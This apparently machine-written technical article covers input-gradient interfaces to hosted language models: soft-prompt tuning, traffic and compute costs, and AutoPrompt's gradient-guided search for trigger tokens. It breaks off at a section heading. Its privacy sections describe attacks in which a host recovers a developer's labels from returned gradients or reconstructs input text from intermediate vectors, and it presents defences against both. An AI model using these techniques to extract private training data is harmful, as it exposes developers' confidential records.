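# Input-gradient access to language models and local soft-prompt tuning with AutoPrompt, P-tuning and prompt tuning

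## Tokens, embeddings, gradients and levels of access to a model

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might fill a gap or come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Many companies keep those weights on their own servers and let outsiders use the model only through an interface that accepts text and returns text. The *host* is the organisation that runs the model and decides what the interface returns. A *developer* is an outside user who wants to adapt the model to a task, such as sorting customer complaints by urgency.

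Input-gradient access is one option between the two. The host keeps the weights private but returns numbers that show how small changes to the developer's input would raise or lower the model's error on the task. The developer can use these numbers to improve a prompt on an ordinary computer, while the host's machines do the heavy computation. Three methods from 2020 and 2021, AutoPrompt, P-tuning and prompt tuning, all use such numbers in different ways.

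### From a sentence to a loss

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, asked language models to complete the sentence "Dante was born in ____". A program called a tokenizer first cuts the sentence into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here the tokens are roughly *Dante*, *was*, *born*, *in* and a special marker for the blank. Each token corresponds to one row of the *embedding table*, a vector of $d$ numbers called the token's *embedding*. In BERT-large, a Google model from 2018 with 340 million weights, $d$ is 1,024, so the five tokens become 5,120 numbers.

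After this lookup, the network works only on vectors. Its later layers apply the same arithmetic to every vector, including one that is not in the embedding table and so does not correspond to any token.

The layers combine the vectors, along with information about word order, and produce an output vector $h$ at the position of the blank. One last step turns $h$ into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

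The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are among the model's weights. The vector $z = Wh + b$ contains one raw score $z_v$ for each vocabulary entry $v$. The softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$ that add up to 1.

The developer knows that the right answer is Florence. A *loss* measures the model's error as a single number, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer, $L = -\log p_{\text{Florence}}$. If the model gives Florence a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. For a whole task, the developer averages the loss over many examples.

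BERT is a *masked* model: in training it learned to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. GPT models are *autoregressive*. They continue a text from left to right, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given only the tokens before it:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_t p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, \dots, w_1)$$

A prompt for a masked model can leave the blank for the answer anywhere, as in "____ is the city where Dante was born", but a prompt for an autoregressive model must leave the answer for the end, as in "Dante was born in".

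### Gradients with respect to weights and to inputs

A *gradient* is a list of slopes. For each number that the loss depends on, it gives the rate at which the loss changes when that number alone moves slightly. If the slope for one coordinate of the *born* embedding is −0.3, then raising that coordinate by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.03. Gradient descent does this for all the coordinates $x$ at once, over and over:

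$$x \leftarrow x - \eta \, \nabla_x L$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step.

The loss $L$ depends on both the weights $\theta$ and the input vectors $x$, so it has a gradient for each. The *parameter gradient* $\nabla_\theta L$ has one entry per weight, and fine-tuning means stepping along it to change the model itself. The *input gradient* $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per input coordinate, and stepping along it changes only what goes into the model. A *frozen model* is one whose weights stay fixed while something else changes.

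For a prompt of 20 vectors for BERT-large, the input gradient has 20,480 coordinates, about 16,600 times fewer than the parameter gradient. Computing it still requires the weights of every layer, because backpropagation starts from the loss and applies the chain rule layer by layer back to the input. A developer without the weights therefore needs someone who has them to run the model forwards and backwards and pass on the gradient.

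How the developer uses the result depends on the kind of prompt. A *text prompt* (also called a discrete or hard prompt) consists of tokens from the vocabulary. A *soft prompt*, or continuous prompt, consists of trained vectors that need not match any token. A gradient step nearly always produces a vector that matches no row of the embedding table. P-tuning and prompt tuning keep this vector, while AutoPrompt uses the gradient only to guide the choice of which token to swap in next.

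Soft prompts can't be typed into a text box and are hard to read, but they seem to hold more information than text prompts. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization*, tuned both kinds of prompt for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a sentiment task, with growing amounts of labelled data. The text prompts improved at first and then levelled off, while the soft prompts kept improving over the whole range. This evidence is limited because it covers one model and one task, and comes from a paper that argues for interfaces that accept vectors. The researchers also tuned the soft prompts with true gradients but the text prompts with TextGrad, in which a language model writes criticisms of a prompt and then revises it. Some of the gap may therefore come from the search method rather than the kind of prompt.

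### What a host can hand over

Hosts can stop at any of several points between showing an answer and giving the whole model away.

| Level of access | What the developer receives | What the developer can adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Text output | The model's answer | A text prompt, by trial and error |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities for some or all candidate tokens | A text prompt, with a measured loss to steer the search |
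| Input gradients | Slopes of the loss with respect to the input vectors | A soft prompt, or a text prompt through gradient-guided search |
| Parameter gradients | Slopes with respect to the weights, or a service that applies them | The weights, or a small set of added weights |
| Full weights | The model itself | Anything, given enough hardware |

The proposal for the middle row comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford report on large general-purpose models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues expected hosts to withhold full access to the weights, partly because of the risk of misuse and partly because most users lack the computing power to exploit it. If a host returns only outputs, developers are left with in-context learning, steering a frozen model with instructions and worked examples in the prompt. Access to parameter gradients, at the other extreme,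 makes full fine-tuning possible. "As a middle ground", they write in section 4.3.1, a host might give gradient access only to the model's inputs, which have far fewer dimensions than its parameters. Developers could then train a continuous prompt for each task.

A footnote adds that the host must allow the input space to be continuous, meaning that the interface must accept vectors as well as text. This feature is known as *vector input*. Training a soft prompt by gradient descent requires both vector input and gradients, but a host could offer either one without the other. If it returned gradients but accepted only text, users could not use soft prompts, but they could still use a method like AutoPrompt, whose prompts are ordinary tokens. Yang and colleagues ask for the reverse, an interface that accepts vectors but returns no gradients.

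The Stanford proposal is only a couple of sentences long, with no experiment or interface design. It also slightly overstates what input gradients would allow. Some of the techniques it cites insert trained vectors at every layer of the network, and a host that returned gradients only for the input layer would not support those techniques.

Most hosts today give much less access than the middle row describes. Yang and colleagues describe text prompts as the main way to customise current services. Developers can automate the trial and error of writing these prompts. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) describes a family of methods that propose candidate prompts, score them on held-out examples and keep the best, using only the model's text output.

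Token probabilities give a finer signal than a count of right and wrong answers, because the developer can compute the loss from them. *Black-box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) shows how to tune text prompts using only a prediction interface's outputs, by estimating a gradient from repeated queries. In *Reliable Gradient-free and Likelihood-free Prompt Tuning* (2023), Shen, Ghosh and colleagues tuned soft prompts without gradients, using an interface that exposes the input embeddings.

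But hosts have been returning fewer token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) surveyed closed models released up to March 2026. OpenAI returned probabilities for up to 20 top tokens with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for none with GPT-5. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 it returned at most five, and only in some configurations. Google offered 20 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and withdrew the feature from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. Anthropic has never offered it for Claude. A list of five makes tuning harder because the target token may not be on it. If Florence ranks ninth, the developer learns only that its probability is no higher than the fifth token's, and cannot compute the loss.

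Access above the middle row is changing too. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gave GPT-5 as its example of a model that users can fine-tune through an interface. OpenAI has since been closing its fine-tuning service to self-serve customers. In May 2026 it barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it barred those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to create new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

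With Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, by contrast, the developer writes a training loop that runs on a machine with no graphics processor. One call makes the host compute parameter gradients for the developer's data and loss function, and another applies them through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. The developer can then download the trained weights. A commercial product therefore already combines a light script on the developer's side with heavy computation on the host's. However, Tinker serves open-weight models, which anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as models of this kind. A developer with the hardware can compute any gradient of an open-weight model without a host.

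Input gradients don't fit neatly into the categories that AI audit researchers use for model access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls access black-box when users can only send inputs and see outputs, grey-box when they get limited information about the model's inner workings, and white-box when they have full access, including to weights and gradients. It also defines "de facto white-box" access, in which users can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. Input-gradient access seems to be grey-box by these definitions, since it gives partial information, but the paper's summary of techniques allows gradient-based attacks only with de facto white-box access or higher. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts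 fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and full access to gradients as white-box, roughly the reverse of the Stanford order.

Levels of access can be ranked by how much they let a user adapt the model or by how much they reveal about it. Fine-tuning ranks above input-gradient access in power to adapt, because a fine-tuning service can change the model's behaviour a great deal, while an input-gradient service leaves the model unchanged. But input-gradient access may well reveal more. A fine-tuning service can keep every gradient on the host's machines, whereas an input-gradient service sends out gradients computed from the weights, and Charnock and colleagues warn that gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer a model.

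### LAMA, SST-2 and SuperGLUE

Most of the evidence on the three tuning methods comes from a few standard tests. One of them, LAMA, by Petroni and colleagues, turns facts into fill-in-the-blank sentences like the one about Dante. Its largest set of facts comes from the database Wikidata and covers 41 relations, such as place of birth, with up to 1,000 facts for each. The usual score is precision at 1, the share of facts for which the model ranks the right word first. Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence template per relation by hand and found that other wordings sometimes scored higher, so they treated their scores as a lower bound on the factual knowledge in a model. Methods that search for better prompts could therefore raise these scores.

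SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, tests whether a model can classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and is scored by accuracy. It is one of the nine tasks in GLUE, an earlier collection of language-understanding tests.

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder successor to the GLUE benchmark after models had scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the 87.1 of non-expert humans. SuperGLUE has eight tasks, including answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and identifying who a pronoun refers to. The training sets range from 250 to about 101,000 examples, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the eight task scores.

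## How a developer tunes a soft prompt through a host that returns input gradients

Suppose a developer wants a hosted model to sort customer complaints into urgent and not urgent, and has a few thousand complaints with the right labels. The developer starts with a soft prompt of, say, 20 vectors of random numbers, and then repeats one training step many times:

1. The developer sends the host the current prompt vectors and a small batch of complaints with their labels.
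2. The host looks up the embeddings of each complaint's tokens, puts the prompt vectors in front of them, and runs the model forward to compute the loss.
3. The host runs backpropagation from the loss down to the input and averages the gradients over the batch.
4. The host returns the loss and one gradient vector for each prompt vector.
5. The developer's *optimiser*, the routine that turns gradients into updates, moves the prompt vectors a small step.

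Because the model is frozen, many developers can train different prompts on one copy at the same time. When training ends, the developer keeps the prompt and sends it with every new complaint. The host therefore has to accept vector input in everyday use as well as during training.

### The chain rule and the local loss

Let $P$ be the matrix of prompt vectors and $E$ the embeddings of one complaint. The model's first layer receives both, $x_0 = [P; E]$. Each later layer turns $x_{j-1}$ into $x_j$, and the last step turns $x_n$ into the scores $z$. The chain rule gives the input gradient as a product:

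$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_n} \cdot \frac{\partial x_n}{\partial x_{n-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial x_1}{\partial P}$$

Anyone with the scores and the correct label can compute the first factor, the slope of the loss with respect to the scores. The other factors depend on the weights, so only the host can compute them.

The developer can therefore compute the first factor locally. *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (Zmushko, Mansurov et al., 2024) describes an interface of this kind with two calls. In the first, the host runs the model forward and returns its outputs. The developer computes the loss and its gradient with respect to those outputs, then sends the gradient back in the second call. The host multiplies it by the remaining factors and returns the result. In the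 paper, the result is a gradient for a set of adapter weights, but the same two calls would work with a soft prompt in place of the adapter.

This arrangement lets the developer use any differentiable loss without sending labels, although the host can often infer the labels from the gradients. It adds a second round trip per step. The host must also either keep the intermediate results of the first call until the developer replies or repeat the forward pass. Zmushko and colleagues assume that the host stores nothing between calls. If the model uses randomness in training, the developer has to supply the random seed so that the second run matches the first.

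### Traffic for a prompt on T5-XXL

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained soft prompts for T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion weights and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. They had the weights themselves and needed no outside host. But their settings, 30,000 steps with 32 examples in each, make it possible to estimate what a gradient interface would have to carry. At 32-bit precision each number takes four bytes:

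| Prompt length | Numbers per step | Traffic per step, each way | Traffic over 30,000 steps, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 vectors | 20,480 | 82 KB | 2.5 GB |
| 100 vectors | 409,600 | 1.6 MB | 49 GB |

The developer sends the prompt to the host, and the host returns a gradient of the same size. Training a 100-vector prompt this way would move more data in each direction than downloading all of T5-XXL, which takes up 42 GiB (about 45 GB), so saving bandwidth is not the reason to do it. Sending 16-bit numbers would halve the data transferred.

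These volumes are still manageable. At 100 megabits per second, transferring the 49 GB would take a little over an hour in each direction, spread over the whole run. A shorter prompt would reduce that time proportionally, and Lester and colleagues found that T5-XXL did well even with a single vector.

The estimate depends on the host averaging the gradients over each batch before returning them. All 32 examples in a batch share the same prompt, so the developer needs only the average. If the host returned a separate gradient for each example, the replies for a 100-vector prompt would total about 1.6 terabytes.

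The run uses 960,000 examples, counting repeats. The model would process each training example between 10 and 4,000 times, depending on the SuperGLUE task. The developer could upload the text once and then refer to each example by number.

The developer has very little to store, and the host does nearly all of the computation. An optimiser such as Adam keeps two running averages for every number it tunes, so a 100-vector prompt and its optimiser state fit in 5 MB. The labels can stay on the developer's machine if the developer computes the loss there, but the text of the examples has to go to the host.

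### Petals

The Petals system runs almost the same loop over the internet. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) built it so that people without expensive hardware could use very large open models such as BLOOM-176B, which has 176 billion weights. Volunteers' machines, called servers, each hold a few consecutive layers of the model and together act as the host.

To tune a soft prompt for classification, the user's machine keeps the embedding table, the prompt and a small classifier. For each batch, it looks up the embeddings, adds the prompt and sends the vectors through a chain of servers. It computes the loss locally from the chain's output. The gradients go back through the chain in reverse order to the prompt, and an ordinary optimiser on the user's machine updates the prompt and the classifier. The servers never change their weights, so users' training runs don't interfere with one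 another.

Unlike the Stanford proposal, Petals requires users to hold the embedding table, which a company with private weights might not want to hand over. For BLOOM-176B, the table contains 3.6 billion numbers and accounts for most of the 12 GB of memory that a user's machine needs.

The traffic is also much heavier, because the vectors for every token of every example cross the network. For 32 examples of 128 tokens each and a 4-vector prompt, that is about 60 million numbers per pass, or 120 MB at 16-bit precision. Petals compresses this to half the size. The prompt is only 57,344 numbers, about a thousandth of the total. A host that looked up the embeddings itself and returned an averaged gradient would avoid nearly all of this traffic.

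With Petals, the developer's machine has more work to do when the task has more possible outputs. In a later and longer paper on the system, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) trained prompts for a two-label classification task from a machine that used no graphics processor. Adding one made no visible difference because the machine had so little to compute. But when they trained BLOOM to predict the next token, a machine without a graphics processor was 5 to 10 times slower than a machine with one, because it had to score all 250,880 tokens in BLOOM's vocabulary for every position in the batch. Calculating the loss locally therefore takes little compute when the task has a few labels, or when the host calculates the scores and returns only the relevant ones.

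### What the backward pass costs the host

When a host only has to produce an answer, it can discard most of a layer's intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them. Backpropagation needs those results again, so the host must store or recompute them. Petals uses *gradient checkpointing*, a standard compromise that stores a few of the results and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches them.

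BLOOM-176B has 70 blocks of layers, and each block receives a vector of 14,336 numbers per token. Storing only these block inputs takes about 2 MB per token at 16-bit precision, or about 8.5 GB for the batch of 32 examples described above. That is small compared with the weights, which take about 352 GB, but a host that serves many developers at once needs this extra memory for every batch in progress. Fine-tuning the whole model with Adam would need almost 3 TB, because the machine would also have to store a gradient and optimiser values for every weight.

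Freezing the weights saves much less time than memory. In full fine-tuning, each layer does two large matrix multiplications in the backward pass. One passes the slopes down to the layer below, and the other computes the gradient for the layer's own weights. Each takes about as much computation as the layer's forward pass. Prompt tuning skips the second, so the host saves only about a third of the total work, even though the tuned prompt may be hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the model. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*

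 reports that LoRA, which also freezes the original weights, uses about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning. For the T5-XXL run, processing the 960,000 examples would take the host roughly as much computation as 1.9 million forward passes.

Measured speeds can be worse than this. With BLOOM-176B spread over three high-end GPUs, Borzunov and colleagues processed 293 tokens per second in the forward pass and 85 in the backward pass, using batches of 32 and a 4-vector prompt. The backward pass took about 3.5 times as long as the forward pass. Recomputing the discarded results would explain a factor of about two, and network transfers or the compressed weights may account for the rest. Lengthening the prompt to 16 vectors slowed both passes by less than 10%. At the measured speeds, running both passes on 960,000 examples of 128 tokens would take about three weeks.

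A commercial host would have more and faster processors, and a developer might need far fewer than 30,000 steps. Still, a training run on a large model takes a lot of computation, and the host would have to charge accordingly.

### Running the training loop on the host: NNsight and Tinker

A developer can nearly eliminate traffic with the host by sending a program once instead of a new prompt at every step. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, built a research service that works this way. A researcher writes ordinary code in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. NNsight turns the code into a graph of operations and sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service with large models already loaded. NDIF runs the researcher's operations between the model's own and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

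The researcher's code can compute gradients and contain a whole training loop, so a soft prompt could train entirely on NDIF's machines, and the researcher would download only the finished vectors. This would move the labels, the loss function and the optimiser to the host. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a private installation of Petals and found similar speeds for plain inference. NDIF was much faster in experiments that changed values inside the model, because Petals had to send those values to the user's machine and back.

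NDIF serves only open-weight models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a company could run the same system without releasing its weights, since users cannot access them directly. Such a company would probably need to restrict which values users may save, because NNsight exposes the inputs, outputs and gradients of every layer.

Thinking Machines' Tinker splits the work differently again. The developer's script controls the training loop, but the host keeps the adapter weights and the Adam optimiser, as the *TrainingClient* page of Tinker's reference documentation shows. No weights or weight gradients need to cross the network during training.

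Tinker also offers the local-loss arrangement. In the procedure that Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* sets out, the host first runs the model forward and returns the log-probabilities of the tokens the developer has chosen. The developer's machine computes the loss from them, along with its slope $g_t$ with respect to each log-probability. The host then runs the model forward and backward with a substitute loss:

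$$\tilde{L} = \sum_t g_t \log p_t$$

Here the $g_t$ are fixed numbers, so $\tilde{L}$ has the same gradient with respect to the weights as the developer's own loss. The host never receives the loss function itself. The extra forward pass raises the computation by half, which fits the estimate above that with frozen weights a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward one. A step can take up to three times as long because of how Tinker schedules the calls. Fireworks AI, another commercial host, offers the same kind of custom loss, also with an extra forward pass.

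### Availability in 2026

Tinker performs the computation that input gradients require, since its backward pass goes through the model's layers to reach the adapters. But its documentation from spring 2026 doesn't offer gradients at the input. The detailed field list in Thinking Machines' *API Reference* includes loss outputs and metrics but no gradients, although the overview page *tinker.types* loosely describes the result of a forward and backward pass as "loss, gradients, metrics". The same list allows token numbers or images as model input, but not embeddings. A developer therefore can't use Tinker to train a soft prompt on a local machine.

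Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote that commercial interfaces in 2024 generally lacked access to activations and gradients. Confirming this for 2026 would require a survey of every large host's current documentation. Tinker is still a useful example because its makers set out to give developers low-level control over training but kept the gradients on their own machines.

A host has good reasons to prefer Tinker's design, which involves less traffic and sends out no gradients that might help someone reconstruct the weights. A host could offer soft prompts in the same way, by storing each developer's prompt and running the optimiser itself. The developer would lose little with plain prompt tuning. P-tuning and AutoPrompt would be harder to support, because P-tuning passes the gradient into the developer's own small network and AutoPrompt uses it to choose words. The host would have to build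 each method into its service, whereas a developer who receives input gradients can try a new method without asking the host.

### Privacy of the developer's text and labels

In the basic arrangement, the host sees the text of every example. Sending embeddings instead would hide nothing, because each one matches a row of the host's embedding table. Running the first few layers locally and sending their outputs isn't safe either. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, reconstructed input text from the vectors that pass between layers. Their accuracy exceeded 90% in two of three settings and was typically above 50% in the hardest, where the attacker could make few queries and had no sample data.

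Labels look easier to protect, since the developer can compute the loss locally. In some cases they are also the only part that needs protecting. Zmushko and colleagues give the example of a bank that matches public social media pages to its own confidential financial records.

Unfortunately, the gradient that the developer sends back can reveal the label. With the usual loss, the slope with respect to the score of token $v$ is

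$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - y_v$$

where $y_v$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other token. If the model gives Florence a probability of 0.2 and Florence is right, the slope for Florence is −0.8, and the slopes for all other tokens are positive. The host only has to look for the negative number. The same thing happens in a multiple-choice example in Tinker's documentation. The position of the correct answer stays in the developer's code, but the host receives four slopes, and the one for the correct answer has the opposite sign to the rest.

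A private classifier on the developer's machine, as in Petals, hides less than one might expect. Suppose it scores the model's output vector $h$ against one vector for urgent, $w_1$, and another for not urgent, $w_0$. The gradient at $h$ is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (p_1 - y)(w_1 - w_0)$$

where $p_1$ is the predicted probability of urgent, and $y$ is 1 for an urgent complaint and 0 otherwise. The first bracket is negative for every urgent complaint and positive for every other one. All the gradients in a batch therefore lie on a single line and point in opposite directions according to the label. The host can sort the complaints into two groups without knowing $w_1$ or $w_0$, and lacks only the knowledge of which group is which.

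Zmushko and colleagues observed this kind of separation when they trained LoRA adapters for DeBERTa, a masked language model, on SST-2. The gradients formed two clusters that a simple algorithm could tell apart. After some training, the model's outputs also formed two such clusters, as the adapters learned to separate positive sentences from negative ones, so protecting the gradients alone is not enough.

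Their defence, P3EFT, treats the two leaks separately. To hide the gradient $g$ at the outputs, the developer uses the fact that the host's part of the chain rule is linear in $g$. The developer can add a large random vector $r$ to $g$ in one request, subtract it in another, and average the two replies:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{backprop}(g + r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{backprop}(g - r) = \mathrm{backprop}(g)$$

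Each request looks like noise. A classifier that Zmushko and colleagues trained on the gradients from one of the two servers reached at most 50.4% accuracy on a balanced test, about as good as guessing. If one host handles both requests, it can add them together, so the developer instead splits $g$ into several random vectors with secret coefficients.

To keep the model's outputs from revealing the labels, the developer trains two or more adapters together and mixes their outputs with secret random weights. An additional penalty discourages each adapter's outputs from revealing the labels on their own. The table compares P3EFT with ordinary LoRA training. "Leak" is the highest score that any of three attacks reached during training. Guessing would score about 50 on SST-2 and on QNLI, a two-label task about whether a sentence answers a question, and about 33 on MNLI, a three-label task about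 whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model and task | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: leak | P3EFT: accuracy | P3EFT: leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, SST-2 | 96.9 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 62.6 |
| DeBERTa, MNLI | 91.9 | 91.5 | 86.9 | 37.4 |
| Flan-T5 Large, SST-2 | 96.1 | 98.3 | 96.1 | 74.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, SST-2 | 97.4 | 99.3 | 95.8 | 68.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, QNLI | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.7 | 62.9 |

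P3EFT greatly reduces the leak, usually with only a small loss of accuracy, though DeBERTa lost five points on MNLI. Some of the remaining leak comes from the text itself. Even without adapters, the attacks scored between 54 and 59 on SST-2, because an untuned model already separates positive from negative sentences to some degree. With two adapters and two disguised gradients for each, the host must also run two forward and four backward passes per batch instead of one of each.

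Zmushko and colleagues expect their approach to work with other small sets of trained weights, but they tested only LoRA. If a soft prompt makes the model write the label as a word, the host can run the prompt on the developer's examples and read off the labels about as accurately as the developer can. A developer who wants to keep labels private would instead need to use a local classifier, with several prompts in place of the mixed adapters.

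The developer sends the updated prompt at every step, so a host that knows the developer uses plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can subtract each prompt from the previous one and divide by $\eta$ to recover the gradient that the developer tried to disguise. Zmushko and colleagues suggest never sending two consecutive steps to the same server. That can work in a network like Petals, where independent people run copies of the same open model. A company with private weights runs all the servers itself, so its customers would have to rely on secure hardware that even the company can't inspect, or add noise to their updates and accept slower training.

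## How AutoPrompt uses gradients to choose prompt words

AutoPrompt produces a text prompt, so it can't keep the vectors that gradient descent would give. It uses the gradient only to predict which replacement words would help, then tests the most promising ones in the model.

In *AUTOPROMPT*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) adapted a search method that Wallace and colleagues had built in 2019 to find phrases that make language models fail. They mainly wanted to measure what masked models such as BERT already know. Fine-tuning makes this harder to measure because the model may learn the task from the new examples. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so if a model does well with one, it probably already had much of the ability.

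### Trigger tokens and the search step

A template fixes where everything goes. For film reviews, it puts the review first, then a few *trigger tokens*, then the blank. The search changes only the trigger tokens, which are the same for every review. They all start out as copies of the mask token, the marker that a masked model reads as a blank. After a search on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with 355 million weights, the prompt for the review "a real joy." was:

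> a real joy. atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ____.

Each step of the search tries to improve one trigger token:

1. Run the model forward and backward on a batch of labelled examples. This gives $g$, the gradient of the log-probability of the right labels with respect to the trigger token's embedding.
2. Give every token $w$ in the vocabulary a score, the dot product $e_w^\top g$ of its embedding with the gradient.
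3. Keep the $k$ tokens with the highest scores.
4. Put each of these candidates into the prompt in turn, and run the model forward on a second batch to measure the log-probability it really gives.
5. Keep the best prompt and start the next step from there.

The score in step 2 comes from treating the log-probability as a straight line around the current embedding $e_{\text{old}}$:

$$\log p_{\text{new}} - \log p_{\text{old}} \approx (e_w - e_{\text{old}})^\top g$$

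The term $e_{\text{old}}^\top g$ is the same for every candidate, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking. The approximation is rough because the gradient is reliable only close to the current embedding, and a swap moves to a different point. Step 4 is therefore necessary. After each step, the search measures the prompt on held-out development data, and it returns the best prompt from the whole run.

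The first three steps take about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, since scoring the whole vocabulary takes as many multiplications as the model's final layer. Step 4 adds $k$ forward passes, and Shin and colleagues set $k$ to 10 or 100 for sentiment. With frozen weights, a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward one, so one iteration takes as much as roughly 12 or 102 forward passes if the batches are the same size. Most of that computation goes to testing candidates, which needs no gradient. The gradient shortens the list of candidates. Without it, the search would need a forward pass for each of the roughly 50,000 entries in RoBERTa's vocabulary to find the best replacement for a single token.

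Even this search covers only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Five trigger tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about $3 \times 10^{23}$ prompts. Because the search swaps one token at a time, it can also get stuck where no single swap helps but changing two tokens together would.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt of a reasonable length is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For any puzzle from a standard family of hard logic problems, they construct a transformer and a task for which a good enough prompt exists only if the puzzle has a solution. The result holds even when the task is a single question and answer. It concerns the worst case, with transformers built for the purpose, so good prompts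 for BERT could still be easy to find. But it does explain why practical methods look for a good prompt without guaranteeing the best one.

### Choosing the label words

When the task is to complete a fact, the right answer is itself a word. For sentiment, something has to connect the words that the model predicts to the labels *positive* and *negative*. AutoPrompt gives each label $y$ a small set of words $V_y$ and adds up their probabilities:

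$$p(y) = \sum_{w \in V_y} p(\text{blank} = w)$$

To find the words, Shin and colleagues first train a logistic classifier, a linear model with one weight vector for each label, to predict the label from the output vector $h$ at the blank. They then apply the classifier to the model's output embeddings, the rows of the matrix $W$ that turns $h$ into word scores, and keep the highest-scoring words for each label. This works because the model predicts a word when that word's row points in a similar direction to $h$. The model therefore tends to predict a word after positive reviews if the word's row points the same way as the classifier's weights for *positive*.

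For RoBERTa, AutoPrompt picked "marvelous" and the fragment "philanthrop" for positive reviews, and "worse" and "incompetence" for negative ones. Using three words per label instead of one raised accuracy by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa. The number of trigger tokens made little difference.

### Results on sentiment and inference

The table shows accuracy on the SST-2 test set. BERT is the base version, with 110 million weights. The linear classifier takes as input an average of the frozen model's output vectors.

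| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 63.2 | 85.2 |
| AutoPrompt | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Linear classifier | 83.4 | 88.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 93.5 | 96.7 |

AutoPrompt beat the handwritten prompt by a wide margin, especially for BERT, but the comparison favoured AutoPrompt. Shin and colleagues wrote a single prompt, "this movie was ____", with "fantastic" and "terrible" as the only label words. AutoPrompt learned from the labelled training set and could use up to five words per label. The linear classifier, which also used the training set, did slightly better than AutoPrompt on BERT and slightly worse on RoBERTa. Fine-tuning did much better than all three on both models.

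The AutoPrompt paper also tests *natural language inference*, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a version without the "neither" label, AutoPrompt reached 87.3% with RoBERTa. The paper calls this comparable to fine-tuned BERT's 95.6%, but an eight-point gap seems too large for that word. On a version with equal numbers of all three labels, AutoPrompt's best score was 69.3%, against 84.0% for fine-tuned BERT.

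Some of the errors seem to come from the label words. RoBERTa was right 84.9% of the time when it predicted contradiction, but only 65.1% when it predicted entailment and 57.3% when it predicted neutral. Contradiction has natural label words, such as "nobody" and "nor". For entailment, the classifier selected "Agency" and word fragments, which have no obvious connection to the idea.

The corrected results for training sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 examples suggest that whether AutoPrompt outperforms fine-tuning on a small dataset depends on the task and the model. The published version of the experiment had a bug. After the correction, fine-tuning did better on sentiment analysis. AutoPrompt kept an advantage on natural language inference, where it matched fine-tuned BERT and clearly beat fine-tuned RoBERTa, whose training runs sometimes failed outright. The paper's introduction still says, too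 broadly, that AutoPrompt has higher average and worst-case accuracy than fine-tuning when data is scarce.

### Retrieving facts with mined and searched prompts

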